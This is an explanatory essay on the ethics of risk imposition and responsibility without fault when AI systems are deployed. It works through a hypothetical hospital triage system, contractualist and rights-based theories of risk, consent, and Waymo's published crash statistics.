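# Justifying the Risks Accepted in High-Stakes AI Deployment, and Responsibility Without Fault

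## What are an accepted risk and responsibility without fault?

An accepted risk is a chance of harm that remains after safeguards and that someone decides to take. Responsibility without fault is what a person or organisation must still answer for, or pay for, when harm occurs and nobody is to blame. Both ideas apply wherever people deploy powerful AI systems among other people, because testing never reduces the chance of a serious error to zero.

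A hypothetical hospital's emergency department sees 50,000 patients a year and wants an AI system to rank them by urgency as they arrive. The company that built the system has tested it on years of old records, and the hospital runs its own six-month trial. The system gives a low rank to a dangerously ill patient about once in 1,000 arrivals. A doctor therefore checks every patient ranked low and catches nine in ten of these errors, which leaves one in 10,000 arrivals, or five patients a year. The hospital expects one of the five to die of the delay and two to suffer lasting injury. It also expects the faster sorting to save four patients a year who would have died under the old arrangement. The board reads these figures and approves the system.

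Some months later, a 52-year-old woman comes in with back pain and normal blood pressure. The system ranks her low, the doctor finds nothing to contradict the ranking, and she dies of a torn aorta in the waiting room. Nobody skipped a test, hid a result or ignored a warning.

### Risk, expected harm and accepted risk

In ordinary speech, a risk is something bad that may or may not happen. Technical usage varies more, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common meanings. In the triage case, "risk" could mean the death, the blind spot in the software that causes it, the probability of the death, that probability multiplied by the severity, or the fact that the decision is made with known probabilities. When judging a deployment, it helps to consider both the probability and the size of the harm. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, does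 this by defining risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how grave its consequences are.

Expected harm turns that composite into a single number. One multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its size and adds up the results:

expected harm = p₁ × h₁ + p₂ × h₂ + …

One expected death among 50,000 patients means a 1 in 50,000 chance of death for each. Adding the two expected injuries requires a common measure, such as years of healthy life lost. Suppose a death takes away thirty years of healthy life and a lasting injury takes away five. Then each patient's expected harm is (1/50,000 × 30) + (2/50,000 × 5) = 0.0008 years, or about seven hours of healthy life. Risk analysts began measuring risk this way after the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an assessment of nuclear power, and expected harm is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines.

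The number is less certain than it looks. The weights of thirty and five are open to dispute, as any exchange rate between deaths and injuries would be. The probabilities have a subtler weakness, which *Risk and Responsibility in Context* (Placani and Broadhead, 2024) describes as the problem of the reference class. The frequency is 1 in 50,000 among everyone who arrives, but it might be 1 in 2,000 among women in their fifties with back pain, and the woman who died belonged to both groups. The hospital must also assume that next year's patients will resemble last year's. Decision theorists reserve "risk" for cases with known probabilities and call the rest "uncertainty", but almost every real decision outside games of chance involves some uncertainty.

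Total expected harm also doesn't show how risk is distributed among people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so a rule of minimising expected harm favours exposing the one person. Many people would choose the other option because they think it is fairer.

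NIST's glossary entry *residual risk* defines the term as the portion of risk left once controls are in place. To estimate this risk, the hospital had to measure the doctor and the system working together, because their errors may be related. A doctor who has just read "low priority" on a screen may look less hard. Multiplying the system's error rate (1 in 1,000) by the doctor's (1 in 10) gives the right answer only if the two fail independently. Safety engineers face the same problem when three valves each fail once in a thousand times. The chance that all three fail together is not one in a billion if the same fire can destroy them all.

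Residual risk becomes accepted risk when someone decides to go ahead despite it. In the triage case, the board made that decision and the patients bore the risk, most of them without knowing of it. Exposing other people to a chance of harm in this way is called risk imposition, and it needs a stronger justification than a risk people choose for themselves.

### Before and after the outcome

An ex ante judgement is based on people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Each patient had a 1-in-50,000 chance of dying through the system's error and a 4-in-50,000 chance of surviving because of its speed, so on these averages each had better prospects with the system than without it. An ex post judgement is based on what happens to people. One woman died, and the patients the system saved probably don't know that it saved them.

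The two judgements differ in the information they use, regardless of when someone makes them. An investigator who asks, a year after the death, what the board could have known is still judging ex ante. The board could also predict much of what would be known ex post. If fatal errors occur independently and average one a year, the chance of at least one death within five years is 1 − e⁻⁵, or over 99%. The board could be nearly certain that someone would die of an error, though it could not know who.

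Neither point of view is plainly the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bridge that must carry one very heavy load and has a 50% chance of collapsing unless engineers reinforce it. They leave it as it is, and it holds. If only the outcome counts, they decided rightly, which is hard to believe. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) discusses a case from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau that counts against judging by prospects alone. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one hidden mine. Only you can clear it, and doing so will certainly give you pneumonia. The explosion would do ten times as much harm as the pneumonia. If prospects are compared person by person, each labourer faces a hundredth of the explosion's harm, which is a tenth of what you face, so nobody has a stronger complaint than you and you may leave the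 mine there. Yet one of the hundred is certain to hit it. Contractualists, who test an act by whether any affected person could reasonably reject the principles that allow it, disagree about whether that person should judge by prospects or by outcomes.

### Justification and excuse

Suppose the woman's daughter asks why this happened. Someone answering her could justify the act by denying that it was wrong, or excuse it by conceding that it was wrong, or at least not the right thing to do, but denying that the agent is to blame. The legal philosopher John Gardner gives everyday examples in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*. Asked "Why did you hit him?", one person justifies the blow by replying that the man was strangling him. Another excuses it by saying that he finally lost his temper after an afternoon of taunts. A third says that a new medicine left him with no idea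 what he was doing, which is neither a justification nor an excuse, because he denies that he was responsible for the blow at all.

J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* treats an excuse as a denial of responsibility, but Gardner distinguishes the two. A person with an excuse still claims to have reacted as a reasonable person might, whereas a person who denies responsibility by pleading delirium gives up that claim.

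In the triage case, the hospital and the doctor would defend their acts differently. The hospital would justify installing the system by saying that the tests were thorough and that the system should save four lives for each death it causes. Whether that is a good justification is open to argument, but in offering it the hospital implies that it would do the same again. The doctor who left the woman in the waiting room would hardly say that, because the woman needed a surgeon at once and leaving her there was the wrong thing to do. The doctor would say that every available sign suggested she could wait, which looks like an excuse. Some legal theorists would call it a justification too, because they hold that an act is justified if it was reasonable on the evidence. The doctor escapes blame on either view.

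### Five senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "risk". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this with a story about a drunken sea captain, which appears in *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, but he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The first "responsible" refers to the duties of a role and the second to a cause. Hart also distinguished liability from capacity, meaning the understanding and self-control that make a person fit to be held to account for anything. If we assume capacity, five senses of "responsible" matter for harm from AI.

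The thinnest sense of responsibility is causal. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. By that test, the torn aorta, the software, the company that built it, the hospital that installed it and the doctor who let the ranking stand all helped to cause the woman's death. On the paper's account, the software is responsible only in this causal sense and for the tasks its designers gave it, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise.

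Responsibility can also mean a duty to look after something, which exists before any harm occurs. The company, as developer, must test the system and be open about its limits. The hospital, as deployer, must decide where to use it, staff the review and monitor the error rate. The doctor must examine patients and overrule the ranking when there is reason to. Porter and colleagues add that whoever holds such a duty should be able to carry it out. A hospital that allowed forty seconds per patient could not fairly make the doctor the last safeguard. In the case described, all three had proper duties and fulfilled them.

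Answerability means being open to a demand to explain and justify what one did. Antony Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), imagines that you find your parked car badly damaged and a driver tells you that he drove into it. You should not blame him yet, because he may have swerved to miss a small boy, or his steering may have failed although he had maintained it conscientiously. But you may expect an explanation, and you could rightly criticise him if he walked off without giving one. Duff concludes that moral answerability is "typically strict", meaning that people owe an account even of harm that they caused by blameless accident. In criminal courts, by contrast, the prosecution must generally prove both the act and a guilty state of mind before the accused has anything to answer for.

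If Duff is right, the daughter may put her question to the doctor, the hospital and perhaps the company, even though they were all careful. The company is the harder case, since it acted long before and at a distance. Porter and colleagues set a stricter condition than Duff. They think it reasonable to ask for an agent's reasons when the agent acted voluntarily and could have foreseen the consequences. The company could foresee that some patient would die in this way, but not that this patient would, so much depends on whether general foresight is enough. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treats the ability to give reasons for one's conduct as the most basic kind of responsibility, but he allows that a person sometimes has no duty to give them.

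Culpability is narrower, since a culpable agent deserves blame for intention, recklessness or negligence. Nobody intended the death, and by the terms of the case nobody was negligent. The board did go ahead knowing that the system would probably kill someone. Whether that was reckless depends on whether the risk was justified, because the usual legal definition of recklessness is consciously disregarding a substantial and *unjustifiable* risk. If the board had no right to impose the risk, then it knowingly did something unjustified, and good trial data would not clear it.

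The last term is liability, which here means a legal duty to bear the cost of the harm. (Duff uses the word more broadly, for exposure to blame or conviction.) Liability often accompanies blame, but it doesn't have to. Gardner points out that an insurer may have to pay for storm damage to a house although nobody did anything wrong. To win a claim in negligence, the family would have to show that someone owed the woman a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her death. The company, the hospital and the doctor all took due care, so none of them breached a duty and the claim fails against all three. Strict liability requires no proof of fault, so the company might have to pay if the law treats the software as a product and a court finds the blind spot to be a defect. The hospital can be liable for wrongs that its staff commit at work, but the doctor committed none. In practice,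 the doctor may be the most exposed of the three. Porter and colleagues report a worry that clinicians who follow a mistaken AI recommendation become "liability sinks", absorbing legal claims for a failure that began well before they acted.

The company, the hospital and the doctor all helped cause the death, but if everyone took due care, they also did their duty. If the risk was also justified, none of them is culpable. Any of them may still have to answer for the death or pay compensation, which are the forms that responsibility without fault can take.

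The case raises two questions. The first is whether the board may impose the risk on patients who have not agreed to it, given that the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. If it may, the second is what anyone owes the family of the woman who died through a decision that was right when the board made it. Some philosophers fear a responsibility gap, in which an AI system causes harm and no person meets the conditions for being responsible. Others, such as Maximilian Kiener with his idea of strict moral answerability, hold that a person can owe an answer for such a harm without having been at fault.

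## When may people expose others to a risk of serious harm?

The hospital board approved a triage system that it expected to kill one patient a year and save four. That decision was comparatively easy because the gain and the loss were both in lives and affected the same group of patients. Theories of risk disagree more when the gain is small or goes to people other than those at risk.

Suppose a product has a more ordinary benefit, saving each of its million users ten minutes a day, or about 61 hours a year. The company expects it to kill one user a year, who would otherwise have lived another forty years. Every user runs the same one-in-a-million risk each year, and nobody can tell in advance who will die. May the company sell the product?

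### Adding up gains and losses

Under expected-value reasoning, the right choice is the option with the highest total of expected benefits minus expected harms, counting everyone affected. American regulators have long used a version of this rule. According to Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, President Reagan ordered federal agencies in 1981 to choose objectives that "maximize the net benefits to society", and Presidents Clinton and Obama reaffirmed the approach. Agencies can't know the benefits beforehand, so the government office that oversees regulation tells them to use expected net benefits.

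The product passes easily. It saves its users a total of 61 million hours a year, or nearly 7,000 years, and the expected loss is forty years of life. An hour saved on errands is worth less than an hour of life, but even if it were worth only a hundredth as much, the gain would equal 69 years of life, which is still more than the expected loss.

This rule has a good deal in its favor because it gives every person's life the same weight and takes account of people who suffer when a risky project doesn't go ahead. If the hospital had rejected its triage system, four patients a year who could have lived would have died. Anyone who objects to trading lives against each other has to explain why those four matter less.

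The usual objection is that the total doesn't show how benefits and losses are distributed. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. If we simply add up benefits, we ought to let Ann die if there are enough headaches. Rüger quotes C. S. Lewis on why that seems wrong. When two people in a room each have a toothache, one can say that the room contains twice the pain, but nobody suffers twice the pain. Similarly, nobody receives the 7,000 years that the product saves, since the most that anyone gets is 61 hours, and one person loses forty years.

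A defender of the rule can reply that societies make this trade all the time. A government that sets a speed limit of 70 miles an hour instead of 30 lets millions of people arrive sooner, knowing that more of them will die. If that is permissible, small gains can sometimes outweigh a death. The objector then needs to explain why we may accept a death for the sake of convenience when it results from small risks to many people, but not when Ann is certain to die.

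### A right not to be put at risk

Rights theories start from the person who may be harmed. If Ann has a right not to be killed, other people's convenience doesn't cancel it, however many of them there are. But this right gives her little protection unless it also covers risks. The legal scholar Barbara Fried, whom Rüger quotes, points out that no act is certain beforehand to harm anyone. Even if I point a gun at your head and pull the trigger, the gun could misfire.

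A right against every risk, however, would forbid almost everything. Morgan-Knapp observes that driving to get coffee carries a tiny chance of a fatal crash. Even going to sleep carries some risk to others, since you might miss a call from a telemarketer who then goes home early and is struck by lightning. Robert Nozick raised the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asking how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing that risk no longer violates anyone's rights.

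One repair is to limit the right to risks above a threshold. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Realm of Rights* (1990) considers such a right, against the imposition of a *high* risk of harm. Suppose the threshold is one in 100,000. The ten-minutes product falls well below it. So does each of 10,000 other products with individual risks of one in a million, yet a person exposed to all of them would have about a 1% chance of dying and no complaint against any of the makers. A bare threshold also doesn't depend on why people impose a risk. It would permit someone to fire at a stranger for fun, using a revolver with a million chambers and one bullet, but forbid an ambulance driver to expose a pedestrian to a risk of one in 50,000 in order to save a patient.

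Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it offers another solution. To infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate it is to do so without sufficient justification. Everyone could then have a right against being put at risk, and the ambulance driver could permissibly infringe it. This seems closer to how people think about emergencies. But it leaves open what counts as sufficient justification, and if enough small benefits can together justify an infringement, the right adds little to the expected-value rule.

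Nozick himself gives compensation an important place. A risky act might be permissible if whoever imposes the risk compensates the people harmed. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) quotes Nozick's definition, on which a payment fully compensates people only if it leaves them no worse off than they would have been without the act. Money can perhaps do that for someone whose barn burns down, but not for a user whom the product kills. Nozick also noticed that people may fear a harm even when they know that full compensation will follow, and paying the victims afterwards does not compensate everyone else who was afraid.

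### What each person could reject

Contractualists try to keep the rights theorist's concern for each individual without forbidding everything. The best-known version of their view is in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles for general behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject would disallow it. Because the principles are general, applying this test means considering what would follow if everyone had permission to act in this way.

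Endörfer identifies two constraints that give the test its content. The first is that people may object only on behalf of a single person, so a million users can't pool their complaints. The second is that a person can't reasonably reject a principle because it burdens them if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Together, they require us to find the strongest individual objection to each principle and choose the principle whose strongest objection is weakest. This rules out killing Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because Bob would object to dying and the others could each object only to that discomfort. The number of people affected matters in Scanlon's theory only when the strongest objections on both sides are equal, and some critics doubt that his theory allows it to matter even then.

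For Scanlon, the reasons that count are also generic. They depend on what anyone in a user's position would normally have reason to want, such as an unharmed body or the freedom to pursue relationships, rather than on what a particular user happens to want.

Bob's objection is easy to identify because he is certain to die. The users of the ten-minutes product face only a chance of death, and contractualists disagree about whether the eventual victim objects to losing forty years or to having run a one-in-a-million risk of losing them.

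### Counting the death in full

On the ex post reading, the victim's complaint has the full weight of the death. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau argues that if we know a principle will harm somebody, that person's complaint should count in full even though we can't yet say who it is. Forty years of life outweigh 61 hours, so on this reading the company may not sell the product.

"Expected to kill one" does not quite mean "known to kill someone", however. If the deaths are independent, the chance of at least one in the first year is

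1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable when each of *n* people runs a risk of about 1/*n*, and treats this as equivalent to being nearly certain that somebody will suffer it. The two aren't equivalent, since on these figures there is a 37% chance that nobody is harmed. Ex post contractualists need some way of discounting in such cases, and Endörfer notes that they haven't agreed on one. If the product sells for five years, the problem mostly disappears, because by then a death is almost certain, as it was at the hospital.

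The more serious difficulty is that the same reasoning would forbid driving. Endörfer discusses air travel, which will sooner or later injure someone on the ground when a part falls off a plane. If we compare that injury with what any single passenger would lose by staying at home, flying would be impermissible. In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), the philosopher Aaron James considers whether the ex post reading could avoid such results by giving weight to the burdens of gathering information and giving up valuable activities. He concludes that these burdens can't outweigh someone's objection to dying prematurely.

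This slightly overstates the problem, because a ban on all driving would also kill people by stopping ambulances and food lorries. Ex post contractualists could therefore weigh the deaths on each side and choose the policy under which fewer people die. The hospital's triage system can be defended in the same way, since it reduces the number of deaths from four to one. (Even if a person killed by an error has a stronger complaint than a person whom nobody saved, the woman with the torn aorta died because the hospital didn't save her in time.) This defence doesn't cover a Sunday drive or a holiday flight, yet most people are confident that these are permissible. Scanlon, who had first framed his theory in ex post terms, conceded in 2013 that this might have been a mistake.

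### Discounting by the chance of harm

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends the ex ante reading, on which a complaint against a risk shrinks in proportion to the probability of the harm. Rüger sets out Frick's main argument, which concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. Three are possible:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
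- Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others.
- Vaccine 3 completely cures 999,000 children and is certain to fail for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify by their genes.

We should expect 1,000 deaths with either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3. An ex post contractualist rejects both in favour of Vaccine 1, because a death is worse than a paralysed leg. Frick thinks it is a mistake to treat Vaccines 2 and 3 alike.

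Suppose that for one child, Ann, death has a value of 0, life with a paralysed leg 8 and full health 10. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain. Vaccine 2 gives her an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Someone who cared only about Ann's interests would choose Vaccine 2 for her. Every other child is in the same position, so someone who cared about each of them would make the same choice for all million children. Whatever happens, that person can say to each child, "When we had to choose, we did what was in your own best interest." Nobody could say this to the children whom Vaccine 3 was certain to fail. Rüger rejects Frick's conclusion but admits to finding the argument "very seductive".

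Applied to the product, the argument gives the result most people expect. A one-in-a-million chance of losing forty years is an expected loss of about 21 minutes, which each user accepts in return for saving 61 hours. Anyone who refused would be choosing a worse prospect for themselves. But the ex ante test doesn't permit every risk. If the product saved each user ten minutes only once instead of every day, they would be giving up 21 minutes of expected life for ten minutes of convenience, and anyone could reasonably refuse.

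So far, though, the ex ante reading permits exactly what the expected-value rule permits. Morgan-Knapp accepts that this must happen whenever everyone faces the same risks and benefits, because what is best in total is then also best for each person. Fried goes further, arguing that risk can be managed only by trading one person's interests against another's, which contractualists set out to avoid.

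### When the risk falls on a few

The two approaches lead to different conclusions when the risk is spread unevenly among users. Suppose the product still saves each of its million users ten minutes a day and is still expected to kill one of them a year, but only some of them are in danger.

| Users at risk | Each one's chance of death | Each one's expected loss | Each one's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
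| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 21 minutes | 61 hours |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 35 hours | 61 hours |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 146 days | 61 hours |

On expected-value reasoning, the product is acceptable in all three cases because the totals are the same. On the ex post reading, it is impermissible in all three if a death is sure to follow. The concentration of the risk matters only on the ex ante reading. Users in the group of 10,000 still have a reason to accept, but users in the group of 100 would give up almost five months of expected life for 61 hours. The expected loss outweighs the 61 hours once the group shrinks to about 5,800.

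Ex ante contractualists can disagree about whether a company may put people at risk who don't use its product. Suppose a million bystanders each face a one-in-a-million chance of death and gain nothing. If we compare the sizes of the objections, the company may go ahead, because a bystander loses 21 minutes in expectation and a user would lose 61 hours if it didn't. Endörfer gives this explanation of the ex ante case for allowing air travel over people who never fly, and adds that most of us put up with such small burdens daily, for instance when we sit across the table from someone clumsy with cutlery.

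Morgan-Knapp proposes a stricter rule, that governments should allow a risky activity only if it leaves nobody worse off in expectation. He gives the example of fracking near his home. He has no drilling rights worth selling, and fracking would put his health and prosperity at risk, so he expects to lose even if the country as a whole gains. His rule would give a veto to anyone in that position. The rule is attractive because it explains what is wrong with putting a hazardous plant in a poor district whose residents get none of the profit. But almost every industry leaves somebody slightly worse off in expectation. Morgan-Knapp admits that if everyone could use this veto, there would be no large-scale energy extraction, and he would be worse off than with fracking.

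Frick himself thinks that ex ante reasoning has a limit. In another of his cases, a miner called Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money would reduce the risk of a fatal accident for each of the mine's 100 other workers from 3% to 1%, which should save two lives. Jones faces certain death, while the risk to each of the others would fall by only two percentage points, so on the ex ante reading we should rescue Jones. If there were 1,000 other workers, the money would save about twenty of them, but no single worker's claim would be stronger, so on the ex ante reading we should still rescue Jones. Frick says that ex ante reasoning "goes too far" here. He accepts that contractualism must be supplemented by another principle that gives weight to the much greater loss of life.

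Rüger replies that if Frick may appeal to overall well-being when the results are unwelcome, ex post contractualists may do the same, and could use it to approve Vaccine 2. He also doubts that they would have to abandon Jones. With 100 workers, the chance that the money would save at least two lives is only about 60%, and the ex post reading does not require anyone to treat two expected deaths as two certain ones. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) examines the conflict that can arise between saving the greatest number and saving those most at risk, a paradox named after the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. John finds that ex ante contractualism fits many such cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all our intuitions, so it may supply only part of an ethics of risk.

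### Victims who exist but cannot be identified

Rüger's main objection to Frick concerns ignorance. Suppose doctors knew which 1,000 children Vaccine 3 would fail, but a computer fault then destroyed the records. Every child's prospects now look as good as they do with Vaccine 2. On the ex ante reading, Vaccine 3 has become permissible, although it will still fail the same 1,000 children.

A second example makes the point more forcefully. A villain has put 26 hostages in 26 boxes, one of ordinary glass and the rest of extra-heavy glass. You must tell him either to shoot at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or to shoot at the other 25, which will leave those hostages slightly but permanently disfigured. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to save her. But suppose that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. With death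 at 0, full health at 10 and disfigurement at 9.5, each hostage has these prospects:

- if he shoots at the 25 boxes: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52
- if he shoots at the ordinary box: 25/26 × 10 + 1/26 × 0 ≈ 9.62

Every hostage would now prefer you to have one of them killed. Rüger finds it incredible that painting the boxes could make this difference. If there were fewer hostages, the answer would reverse, so whether somebody dies depends on the number of people with minor injuries. Contractualists objected to this same dependence in the case of Ann and the headaches.

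In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi took this kind of reasoning to its limit by asking which society people would choose if each had an equal chance of being anyone in it. He concluded that a rational person would choose the one with the highest average well-being. If ex ante contractualists allow people to be that ignorant about themselves, they end up adding gains and losses much as utilitarians do. James rejects Harsanyi's approach and aims to separate the "good aggregation" that public policy needs from the "bad aggregation" of utilitarianism. John Rawls also disagreed with Harsanyi, arguing that people who might find themselves enslaved or otherwise disadvantaged for life would refuse to gamble and would choose the society whose worst-off members fared best.

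Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, suggests discounting complaints only for objective risk and not for ignorance. Someone is already in the ordinary box, so her complaint counts in full even though nobody knows who she is. This seems right for the hostages but is harder to apply to real products. The victim of the ten-minutes product is already doomed when she buys it if it kills only people with a rare, undetected allergy, but not if it kills through a random failure, and a manufacturer may not know which is the case. Rüger also doubts that physical chances of the required kind exist, and Frick assumes that all the relevant probabilities reflect people's evidence.

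What a deployer knows, and what it could find out, therefore matters in practice. The hospital's system improved the average patient's prospects. But if the risk of a fatal error is 1 in 2,000 for women in their fifties with back pain, that risk is about six times as large as the average patient's gain from faster sorting. Unless faster sorting helps these women far more than the average patient, the system worsens their prospects and they have a strong complaint. The hospital could answer this complaint by having doctors assess them without the system. A hospital that never broke down its errors by group would have no reason to do this, and a crude version of the ex ante reading would put it in a better moral position because of its ignorance.

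Frick answers that one must look for such information, within justifiable limits on the burden of searching. James adds that how much information an agent must use depends on the agent's position. The risk that I will kill someone on one trip to the shops may be too small for me to take into account. But a regulator who can see the pattern over thousands of trips may have to act on it, and a company with a million customers is in a position more like the regulator's.

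### Cautious people and bold people

Frick's argument assumes that anyone who cared about Ann would pick the option with the highest expected value for her. But people differ in how much risk they will accept for a given gain. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, objects that the ex ante approach ignores these differences, and that some people could therefore reasonably reject the level of risk it allows. Scharding proposes taking individual attitudes to risk into account, in a way similar to the philosopher Lara Buchak's work on rational choice.

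Buchak's idea is that people may reasonably give more weight to the worst outcome than its probability suggests. In a gamble with two outcomes,

value = worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome),

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious.

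Such caution doesn't change the decision about the original product. The cautious user counts the risk of death at roughly double its expected size, as a loss of 42 minutes, and still gains 61 hours. A user would have to count it at more than 170 times its expected size to refuse. But suppose that the danger falls on 8,000 users. Someone indifferent to risk as such would count the expected loss as 44 hours and should still accept, while the cautious user would count it as about 88 hours and should refuse. Scharding's objection therefore matters most when the risks are neither negligible nor plainly excessive.

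It is unclear how far the company must go to accommodate the cautious user. If the most timid person affected can always veto a risk, we return to a right against nearly all risk. Scanlon's generic reasons could limit this veto, because they exclude unusual personal preferences. But being willing to pay extra to avoid a small chance of death is hardly unusual, and p² isn't an extreme case. People who can choose whether to buy the product can decide for themselves. The difficulty remains for bystanders, who all face the same level of risk whatever their attitude to it.

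### A fair system of risks

In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Sven Ove Hansson avoids the problem of vetoes by judging whole practices, such as driving, rather than asking whether each car journey benefits every pedestrian it endangers. A pedestrian may also take buses, eat food that came by road, and drive, endangering some of the same people who endanger her. On Hansson's criterion, which Morgan-Knapp quotes in full, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if two conditions hold. First, the exposure must belong to a "persistently justice-seeking social practice of risk-taking" that benefits her and that she accepts by using what it offers. Second, she must have as much influence over her exposure as everyone in her position could have without losing the benefits that justify the exposure.

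Applied to the earlier cases, the criterion allows ordinary driving without adding up strangers' minutes. It counts against the version of the product that endangers only bystanders, unless they belong to a wider exchange of risks and benefits and gain from it. It also requires more of the hospital than a favourable balance of lives. The triage system may work to the patients' advantage, but the board approved it without giving them a say, and most didn't know it existed. If a patients' council could have reviewed the plan without losing the four lives a year, the second condition required the board to consult one or give patients influence in some other way.

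Morgan-Knapp objects that Hansson doesn't say how much concern for justice a practice must involve, or who must have it. He also fears that the criterion may be uninformative, because it relies on whether a practice seeks justice to determine when imposing a risk is not an injustice. Much also depends on how we draw the boundaries of a practice. A fracking company could describe its wells as one part of a national energy system that benefits everyone, while the people who live beside them could say that the relevant practice is fracking in their valley. Hansson's demand for influence helps a little, since the residents would at least take part in the argument over which description to use.

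Another worry is that using a practice may not amount to accepting it. Someone who takes up paragliding has plainly accepted its risks, but a patient who visits the only emergency department within fifty miles is there because she needs a doctor. Her visit is little evidence of what she thinks of the department's software.

### Consent

The contractualist tests ask what people would have reason to accept, not whether they have accepted it. Actual consent changes what others may do to a person. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who has agreed to it but not on one who has refused, even if the odds are the same and the refusal is foolish. James discusses a hypothetical case in which the only reliable way to spur medical advances that would save millions of lives is a lottery whose losers are forced to undergo experiments. Everyone might have better prospects of survival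 with the lottery than without it. James suggests that the probability of harm may not be what matters here, because each person's interest in deciding what happens to their own body could rule out justifying the lottery by the lives it would save.

For consent to justify a risk, people must know about it and have a reasonable alternative. James draws both conditions from two of Scanlon's examples. In one, workers may die while building television transmission towers. In the other, a technician called Jones is trapped under equipment in a transmitter room, suffering painful shocks, and freeing him at once would mean interrupting a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we must free Jones, but he doesn't think we must stop building towers. James suggests that the builders may have chosen a job with known dangers, whereas Jones either suffered a freak accident that he couldn't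 have considered when he took the job or had no adequate alternative work. James holds that employers can still owe continuing safety improvements, when these are affordable, even to people who choose a dangerous job.

Users of the ten-minutes product could meet both conditions, because the company can tell them that it expects one death per million users a year, and they can do without the ten minutes. That would answer much of the ex post contractualist's complaint, since the victim would have chosen the risk and not merely had reason to choose it. But a general willingness to use a product is weak evidence that people have understood a one-in-a-million risk, so part of the complaint would remain. If the company knew that the risk was much higher for some users, a warning that gave only the average would not secure those users' informed consent.

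Emergency patients are in a weaker position. The hospital could put up a notice and let them ask a doctor to assess them without the software, but some arrive unconscious, and others are in too much pain to compare error rates. Bystanders are worse off still. The operator of a driverless car can't ask everyone who might cross the road in front of it, and if it needed everyone's consent, a single refusal would keep the car off the road. A city can usually offer these people at most a vote or a public hearing, which gives them some of the influence that Hansson requires, but those who vote against the cars and lose will face the risk without having consented to it.

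## Is an AI system justified if it harms fewer people than humans do?

A company can't ask every pedestrian for consent, so it usually defends its driverless cars by arguing that they hurt fewer people than human drivers do. Companies make similar arguments for many AI systems, but cars are a good test because injuries are fairly easy to count and the police have recorded human crashes for decades.

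### Waymo's safety record

The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 Waymo estimates for human drivers. Over the whole distance, the cars had about 182 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,023 at the estimated rate. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less common.

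The 1,023 crashes are Waymo's own estimate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo staff, describes the method. Waymo starts with state records of miles driven and police-reported crashes, keeping only the kinds of vehicle, road and place that match its service. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. Finally, it raises the human figure to account for unreported crashes. According to a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, whereas Waymo must report all of its own.

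Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the human rate even without the last adjustment, which might seem to favor Waymo unfairly. Without it, the human rate would be about 0.68 × 3.77 = 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reached a similar result with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each crash that driverless-car companies had reported and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Over some 50 million Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, they found 68% fewer such crashes than among human drivers in the same areas, and 81% fewer in which someone was hurt. They still relied on Waymo for the mileage, because no federal rule requires companies to publish it. They also found that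 about half of the crashed cars were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, since crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also 82% rarer in Waymo's analysis, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

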